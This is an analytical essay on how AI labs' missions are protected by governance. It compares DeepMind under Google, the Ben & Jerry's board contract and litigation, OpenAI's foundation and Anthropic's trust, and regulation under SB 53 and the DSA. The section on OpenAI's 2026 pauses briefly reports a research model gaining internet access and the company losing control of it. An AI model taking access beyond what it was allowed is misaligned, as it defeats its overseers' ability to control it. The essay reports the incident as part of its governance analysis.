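Google ended the talks. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021, according to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh adds that an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work. The founders had wanted an ethics board to check Google's own decisions.

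Google argued that it had paid for the research and depended on it. Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future, and Alphabet had put billions of dollars into it. The argument is strong because few boards would give up control of technology that their main business needs, and Alphabet's shareholders could fairly have asked what they were getting in return.

The same argument had been much weaker in 2014, when Google had spent nothing on DeepMind and none of its products relied on the lab. Each year of funding strengthened Google's claim, while DeepMind became less able to manage alone. By 2021 DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with except the threat that they and their staff would leave.

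Hassabis later came to think that such structures matter less than taking part in the company's decisions. Some evidence supports this view. bdnews24 (2025) reported that he turned down an offer from OpenAI around 2019 to set up a joint venture on advanced AI. He also surprised staff by not prioritizing a project on financial trading, which had reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock. He was able to put research ahead of that income even though no contract gave him the right to do so.

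However, a say in the parent company's decisions depends on one person's job, and Hassabis no longer runs Gemini. It is also hard to tell whether an adviser has changed the company's position or come to agree with it, as happened with the military promise.

### What became of the military promise

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that covered the whole company, not just DeepMind. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. But they were a policy rather than a contract, so Google could change them at any time.

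In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it, including on national security. Hassabis had been one of Google's most influential people on AI for years by then. The post suggests he no longer wanted to keep the pledge, though he may have been unable to save it.

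According to *Time*, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to cut off military users and create a body to keep the lab's technology away from them in future. This was roughly what the founders thought they had obtained ten years earlier. The 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose went ahead despite a larger protest.

Google could argue that it has not broken the 2014 promise, because the promise concerned DeepMind's technology and Gemini comes from a lab that also contains the former Google Brain. That argument might succeed in court if the contract defined the technology narrowly. A promise about a lab's work can lapse in practice when the parent mixes that work with its own, unless the contract also covers whatever the combined lab builds. DeepMind's staff could have raised this problem before the 2023 merger,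 but they had no power to delay it.

### The contract Ben & Jerry's signed

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million (Clark, 2000, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*). Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on subjects such as military spending, and its founders wanted that to continue. Co-founder Ben Cohen later filed the sale contract in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), so outsiders can check what Unilever promised.

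The contract created a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors, two came from an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, one came from Unilever, and the last was Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Each group of directors chose its own candidates every year, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could not remove an independent director unless most of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

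The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found the step inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting some of the directors in good faith.

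A similar board at an AI lab could block the release of a model or its sale to an army, but the parent would still decide how many chips the lab got. The board would therefore protect the lab's public-benefit aim fairly well, but would hardly protect its aim of advancing AI capabilities.

Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the arrangement would last forever: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the directors.

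The contract is much less generous about who may go to court. It gives rights only to the companies that signed it, apart from a short list of exceptions:

| Promise | Outsider with a right to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Unilever will not remove independent directors | Anyone who was a director just before the breach |
| Unilever will elect the directors' candidates | Any such director, or the rejected candidate |
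| The board has primary responsibility for mission and brand | None |
| Unilever will consult directors about the chief executive | None |
| Ben & Jerry's will give to charity every year | None |
| Ben & Jerry's will keep its "liveable wage" and, for five years, its base in Vermont | Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, acting together |
| The Foundation will receive a single gift of at least $5 million | The Foundation |

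Ben & Jerry's had signed the contract and could sue over any of these promises, but Unilever was about to own the company. The drafters clearly saw the problem, since they gave individuals the right to defend the directors' seats, though nobody outside the company could defend the work the directors were appointed to do.

### What happened to the board

The arrangement seems to have worked for about twenty years. In their filing, the Foundation and the directors say the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. They also say Unilever gave the Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. This is one side's account, but Unilever had little reason to oppose most of these things, because good ingredients and a reputation for charity help to sell expensive ice cream.

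In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand's rights in Israel to Avi Zinger, a local businessman. In July 2022, Ben & Jerry's sued to block the sale because the contract gave its board authority over the brand (Fortune, 2022).

Both sides had agreed in the contract that a breach would cause "irreparable damage" and that the injured party could get an injunction. In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter nevertheless refused to stop the sale, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. According to the directors, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to organisations that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. It also agreed to pay at least $20 million over ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

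After about a year of peace, the directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post for President Trump's inauguration because the post mentioned him, and had forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, resigned in September 2025 because he believed the company had lost its independence.

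In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within about ten days Magnum had removed Mittal and introduced term limits that forced out two more directors. It told another three to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", or lose their seats, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late January six of the eight directors had gone. The remaining two had ties to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

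The contract forbids the owner to remove independent directors. Magnum argued that it had not removed them, but that they had become ineligible under its new rules, which included a nine-year limit. The directors said this amounted to removal and pointed out that the contract does not limit their total years of service. Magnum maintained that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with normal corporate practice, in a statement carried by VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

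Magnum applied the nine-year limit for independent directors retroactively, during a lawsuit that these directors had brought, and it lost none of its own directors under the new rules. Such limits are common, particularly in Europe, but good governance was probably not Magnum's only motive.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, including those about censorship. He wrote that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). He conceded that the limits on the directors' power to sue were in tension with the authority the contract gave them.

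Two claims about missed payments under the 2022 settlement survived in full. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, which is consistent with the contract, since it lets individuals sue on only a few subjects, including the removal of directors. As Magnum stressed, the judge decided only that these claims could proceed, and he may still reject them (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*).

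Five days after the ruling, with the rest of the case still undecided, Magnum-owned Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it meant to replace the Foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement, while Cohen said they were improper. Under the contract, the independent directors fill their own vacancies, but the clause does not cover what happens when none of them is left.

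The new directors may turn out to be good ones. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have worked on civil rights, economic equity, free speech and environmental justice. But they have seen what happened to their predecessors. Cohen has given up on the contract as a remedy and is campaigning for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's, Fortune (2026) reported.

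### What would make a promise hold

The contract protected Ben & Jerry's far better than informal promises protected DeepMind, and a few more clauses might have saved the Ben & Jerry's board. A lab negotiating a sale can learn most from the contract's failures.

The easiest gap to close is the lack of standing, the right to bring a case. One sentence in the contract could have let any independent director, or the Foundation, enforce the board's authority over the mission. For an AI lab, that right should belong to someone outside the corporate group, such as a university or a charity that the parent doesn't fund. Each promise needs its own party with the right to enforce it. A right that two named people must use together, like the one Ben & Jerry's gave Morgan and Furman, is unlikely to last as long as the company.

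Whoever has the right to sue also needs money to do so. Unilever promised to pay Morgan's and Furman's reasonable legal fees, but the contract did not require it to pay the fees of later directors who sued to keep their seats. In 2022 Ben & Jerry's told the court that Unilever had frozen its directors' pay. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation is in a worse position because it is suing the company that supplies its income. In July 2026 the Foundation warned that its operations were at risk unless its funding resumed, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funds (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

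The contract lets the owner stop funding the Foundation if a trustee disparages Ben & Jerry's or its management, or if, after ten years, the Foundation's work is no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever. A buyer could avoid this problem by paying for enforcement in advance. A legal fund worth 0.1% of what SpaceX paid for xAI would have held $250 million.

Control over appointments has to include control over the rules on who may serve. Magnum could change the eligibility rules for independent directors, so it did not need to win a vote among them. A safer contract would freeze those rules and name an outside body to fill the seats if they all became vacant.

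Making directors so hard to remove could also protect those who commit misconduct. Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued Unilever for defamation over earlier accusations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). If such an accusation were true and her fellow directors protected her, the owner would have had no proper way to act on it. This would be even more worrying with a board that chooses its own members and controls the release of very capable AI. Letting an arbitrator remove directors for proven misconduct would address the problem better than giving that power back to the parent.

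The hardest problem is securing a remedy large enough to deter a breach. Suppose a parent would gain $100 million by breaking a promise and releasing a model two months early, with a 50% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. It can expect to profit unless the damages are at least $200 million. American courts generally won't enforce damages fixed in a contract if they are far out of proportion to the claimant's likely loss, and a charity suing over an early release would have lost almost nothing itself. Ben & Jerry's contract required the seller to pay $11.9 million if some of its breaches made the deal collapse, but set no payment for a breach of the mission.

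That leaves court orders, which can come too late. The directors proposed their ceasefire statement in December 2023, and a court took until August 2026 to rule on whether they could even sue over it. By comparison, Google went from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 in less than a year. A lab would do better with a rule that blocks certain actions until the outside party agrees, such as one requiring its signature before a release or a military contract. The parent would then have to go to court to get its way, so the delay would hurt the parent instead of the lab. The parent could still ignore the rule, but it would have a harder time presenting that as a disagreement over wording.

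Such a rule could also do harm if circumstances changed and nobody could amend it. In 2014 few people foresaw chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and a ban that seemed sensible then might now block useful work such as defence against cyberattacks. Ben & Jerry's contract handled this well by requiring an outsider's written consent for any change to a promise that person could enforce. When the companies revised the terms of a fund for social enterprises in July 2000, they included a line for Morgan and Furman to sign.

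A buyer will agree to such terms only if it wants the lab badly and the lab has other options. Unilever's lawyers designed Ben & Jerry's independent board to make Unilever's bid stand out from the others, according to the directors' filing. DeepMind needed money in 2014 but still had something Google wanted, so it could probably have got more in writing than it did. Nobody could demand such terms on xAI's behalf because Musk was on both sides of the sale.

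## Labs whose owners are meant to serve the mission

DeepMind's founders asked for an independent structure after they had sold the lab, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had no parent company and could write their own rules. OpenAI now answers to a foundation, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Both bodies have real legal powers, but there is little public evidence that either has used them to prevail in a dispute over money. The clearest attempt was at OpenAI in 2023, and it failed within five days.

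### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its stated goal was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors soon realised that donations would not pay for their plans.

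In 2019 OpenAI's board moved the staff and the operating business into a new company that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors fully controlled this company. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, as a company that built AGI might.

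OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the company, presumably expecting a return.

### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, plus warrants (rights to buy more). OpenAI also dropped the profit cap, so the investor in the example would now keep all $3 billion, and the Foundation would gain only through its own shares.

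The Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares, about 49% of all shares (two-thirds of 74%), can remove up to a third of the directors within 12 months. The Foundation then chooses the replacements.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the change and secured commitments that go well beyond ordinary PBC law. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding on safety and security. A Foundation safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

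If investors want a model released in March but testing will take until May, this committee can delay the release. Investors could not complain that it had ignored their interests, because it has to ignore them when it decides on safety. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, the attorneys general are outside the company and don't need its money. But they have many other duties, and judging the safety of a frontier model isn't a normal part of their work.

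Nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation is also a director of the company, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The Foundation can hardly act as a check on the company's directors when most of them are also its own. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thought this made little difference, since the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

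Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued over its move away from its original mission. A federal jury rejected his claims on May 18, 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claims at $150 billion. Musk had a conflict of interest in defending the mission because he owned a competing lab. After his defeat, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its commitments.

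### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders started with a company and then gave a trust power over its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one special share, which carries no right to profits but elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees:

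- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their fellow trustees. Of the five who began in 2023, only Shah remains. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment, but no current trustee is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can pick sensible directors without being AI researchers, but they would need a lot of help if they had to judge for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release.

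The trust did not always use even the power it had. It could elect four directors, a majority of the board, but it went without that majority for months because one of its seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, as of early October, the seat had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie.

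Outsiders disagree about which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among them, whereas loops thinks ordinary shareholders elected her and the trust elected Chris Liddell. Either way, the board would have split three to three. But if the trust used one of its seats for a founder, it was less of a check on management than you would expect from its four seats.

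### Who can overrule the trustees

A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust, and presumably abolish it, without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes this power as a failsafe that protects stockholders. The required majority grows over time, on the theory that the company needs to be more firmly committed as its technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic had not said how large the majority must be. loops found nothing in the charter that lets stockholders override the trust, so the power is probably in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October.

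*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the concern that trustees have little real power if stockholders can overrule them. The same critic later obtained the company's charter and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the concerns still stood in some form, though the charter revealed nothing worse. The trust agreement lets the company and large stockholders enforce the trust's terms, but the public, which the trust exists to benefit, apparently cannot enforce them.

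Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which changed who can use the failsafe. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders receives one share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The public's shares and the founders' ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. According to the filing, public shareholders generally can't affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

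The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the stock. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 847 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together the seven own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the stock but still 50.1% of the votes.

In June, Fried expected the failsafe to make the trustees careful not to anger investors. The new shares have probably made that threat much weaker. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of shares for a few limited matters, vote with them. The trustees may therefore depend on the goodwill of the managers they are supposed to check.

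Control of Anthropic could shift again if its founders disagree or leave. Without a majority among the founders, their special vote is split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, which would give outside shareholders the decision. The founders' share lapses once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust would then be the strongest body at Anthropic, because its own share doesn't expire.

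| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | 26% of the company, plus warrants | None |
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, profit and others affected |
| Direct power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None |
| Who can take its powers away | Nobody without the attorneys general becoming involved | A supermajority of stockholders |

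### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is also a PBC. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean hoped that outside a public company he could more freely make decisions that do not purely serve the company's finances. PBC status permits such decisions, but whoever controls the board still has to want them.

BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in December that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion in its first large funding round. At the $8,364 a month that Google pays SpaceX for each chip, the whole sum would rent about 12,000 chips for a year. Google rents about 110,000 from SpaceX alone. If Discovery Loop wants to train frontier models, it will need far more money, and Alphabet is an obvious source because it already invests in the company and supplies its computing power. After four months, Discovery Loop has no public record of giving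 up money for its mission.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors were worried, at least in part, about how fast he was turning research into products. Personal conflicts may have mattered too. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand.

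No investor could vote the directors out. But Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new research team there, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. When an executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On November 22 the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. All but one of the other directors left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

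That director was probably right about the nonprofit's duties, but the argument didn't help. If the staff had left, they could have rebuilt much of OpenAI inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. The board's practical choice was between a lab run by Altman that it partly controlled and one that it didn't control.

The staff had used the threat of resignation against the board, whose job was to guard the mission. Many employees owned part of OpenAI and stood to lose a lot if it collapsed, though some may have trusted Altman more than the board.

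The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors little explanation, and their accusation was too vague for outsiders to assess. Former directors later testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. If they had published their evidence at the time, more staff might have supported them. But even a better-prepared board would have faced the same threat, because it could not have kept the researchers or replaced Microsoft's money.

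### OpenAI's pauses and dismissals in 2026

OpenAI has since paused work twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

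Eleven days without that work sets back a company competing with several rivals, so the pauses are better evidence of commitment to the public-benefit aim than any wording in a mission statement. They are weaker evidence that the Foundation makes a difference. A company that has just lost control of a model has ordinary business reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, and a worried parent company might have ordered the same pause. It would be stronger evidence if the Foundation's safety committee had blocked a release that Altman wanted, but no such case has become public.

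On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

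The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without seeing the investigation's evidence. Whether or not it was fair, other researchers may now hesitate to speak to an outside evaluator, and the Foundation's committee would then also learn less about the models it is supposed to judge. OpenAI's structure has not prevented a kind of dispute that also arises at labs without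 such a structure. Devin Kim, for example, has accused xAI of dismissing him for raising safety concerns.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

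A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

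Google let the Pentagon use Gemini. Anthropic faced a similar choice and kept to narrower limits, even when that brought it into conflict with the government.

Anthropic survived the refusal. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and the company then completed a very large share sale. It could not have been sure of either when it refused. The refusal may have attracted some customers and researchers.

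It is less clear whether the trust played any part in the refusal. Founders who care about these limits and control the company are enough to explain it, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to insist. Fried told Gioino that the structure had not been tested. A test would require management to want a profitable deal that the directors elected by the trust considered wrong.

### Investors and suppliers in place of a parent

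Anthropic has no parent that can cut its budget, but it has contractual commitments that Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts at roughly $900 billion over many years. Nearly all of this is for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30.

- Revenue at the third-quarter rate: $16.8 billion × 4 = $67.2 billion a year
- All commitments: $900 billion ÷ $67.2 billion = 13.4 years of revenue

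The company can easily pay next year's bills. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. But over the longer term the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, so it would be costly to withhold a model for six months or turn away a large class of customers. SpaceX's leases similarly add to the pressure on it to rent out its chips.

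Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in shares without general voting rights. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft bought similar shares in November. Google also sells chips to Anthropic, competes with it through Gemini, and has agreed to lend or invest up to another $10 billion on certain conditions. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

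Anthropic is still in a better position than DeepMind. Alphabet can take chips away from its lab at any time, whereas Anthropic's suppliers have to keep to their contracts and compete with one another for its business. The protection depends on the contract, though, and SpaceX can end its rental to Anthropic on 90 days' notice. OpenAI was more exposed in 2023, when it relied on Microsoft for both money and computing power. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but its offer to hire Altman and his colleagues did more to reverse Altman's dismissal than a board seat could have.

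Even without a parent company, Anthropic also faces competitive pressure to build more capable models. In its filing, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes a plan to have AI improve AI and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

### Do guardians do too little or too much?

Most scholars who criticise these structures expect the guardians to do too little. A guardian gets no reward for serving the public well, while investors, business partners and staff with shares push for profit. After Altman's return to OpenAI, the law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that even creative governance "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

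Fried and Reiter also warn of the opposite danger, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Guardians who answer to nobody may do too much and damage both the investors and the mission. In the dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in the West Bank, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the Israeli licensee gained a permanent right to sell there. OpenAI's directors removed Altman partly over safety, but he returned to the job and several safety-minded researchers left.

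Foundations control many successful companies, but Fried and Reiter argue that those cases are different. Bosch and Patagonia have no profit-seeking outside investors. Novo Nordisk and Hershey do, but their controlling foundations have aims that fit well with making money. Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which guardians could override investors for a mission that might sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

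Three cases are very few, and the two failures are only partial evidence against guardians. The Ben & Jerry's board worked tolerably for about twenty years, which is longer than most AI labs have existed. Some researchers who left OpenAI continued their safety work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic. Fried discloses in the paper that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

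Anthropic's failsafe is one way to reduce the danger that guardians will do too much, because guardians who fear removal will try not to provoke it. Fried and Reiter favour it for this reason, but accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. That may be a reasonable trade-off for ordinary companies, but a lab that might build AGI needs guardians mainly for the case in which they have to overrule nearly everyone. Fried and Reiter reply that stockholders would probably not remove guardians when humanity was really at risk, but this assumes that stockholders could recognise the danger in time.

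Their most troubling argument is that if one lab gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, a lab without guardians can take it, so the public gains little. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could still get a frontier model because Google was willing to supply Gemini. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow its development unless its rivals do too.

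## Who answers for safety inside a corporate group

When a lab turns down profitable work to protect its mission, a rival can take that work. A law that binds every lab prevents this, but lawmakers then have to decide which company in a group must comply and whose revenue counts when a regulator sets a fine. The liability shield that stops xAI's private creditors from pursuing SpaceX gives SpaceX much less protection against a regulator that looks at the whole group.

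### California counts the parent's revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

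An independent lab with $400 million in revenue is therefore exempt from most of the law, but a lab with $50 million has to comply if its parent has $600 million. A rich company can't avoid the rules by training its models in a subsidiary that has no customers. SpaceX's purchase of xAI didn't change how the law applies to Grok, because Musk already controlled both companies, and X and xAI alone took in $3.2 billion in 2025.

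Whether a developer must comply with California's AI safety law depends on its parent's revenue, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation regardless of that revenue. SpaceX's AI segment spent $1 million on chips and data centres about every eight minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

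They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass the reports to the developer's officers and directors at least once a quarter. In a wholly owned lab, those officers and directors may have little power. A warning could reach the subsidiary's board, as the law requires, without the parent's board seeing it.

### The maximum fine on X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), fines can reach 6% of "the total worldwide annual turnover of the provider", so the maximum fine depends heavily on which company counts as the provider.

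X is part of SpaceX's AI segment, so its 2025 revenue can't have exceeded the segment's $3.2 billion. For one infringement, the maximum fine based on 2025 revenue is:

- X alone: at most 6% × $3.2 billion = $192 million
- All of SpaceX: 6% × $18.7 billion = $1.12 billion

The European Commission has adopted the wider reading in principle but has not yet needed it. In December 2025, two months before SpaceX bought xAI, the Commission fined X €120 million for using misleading blue checkmarks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and refusing data to researchers. None of these breaches concerned AI, but the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) calculates the maximum fine from the turnover of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk".

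X had refused to supply figures for that unit, so the Commission never calculated the cap. It didn't have to, because all three fines together came to less than 6% of the turnover of X's own holding company, which implies a turnover of at least €2 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was not based on the revenues of Musk's wider group of companies. This is compatible with the decision, since the Commission can set a fine well below the cap.

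### How the Commission reaches the owner

The DSA doesn't define "provider". X argued that the word meant only the Irish company that runs the service in Europe, and that Musk's other companies worked in unrelated markets. The Commission replied that a subsidiary may be unable to comply by itself if its parent makes the important decisions. It therefore treats companies that act as a single economic unit as one provider, which can even include the controlling shareholder.

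The European Commission held Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings, X Holdings and X's Irish company each liable for the whole fine in its decision on X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It borrowed the test for liability from competition law, which presumes that a company that owns 100% of another exercises decisive influence over it, unless the owner can prove otherwise. For Musk, the Commission also relied on his posts, such as those announcing the new checkmarks and the end of free data access. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) concludes that enforcing the DSA has become partly a matter of corporate governance.

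American law gives a cautious parent company some reason to leave its lab alone, since interfering makes the parent easier to hold responsible. The European presumption weakens that incentive, because a parent that owns all the lab's shares is presumed responsible unless it proves it hasn't interfered.

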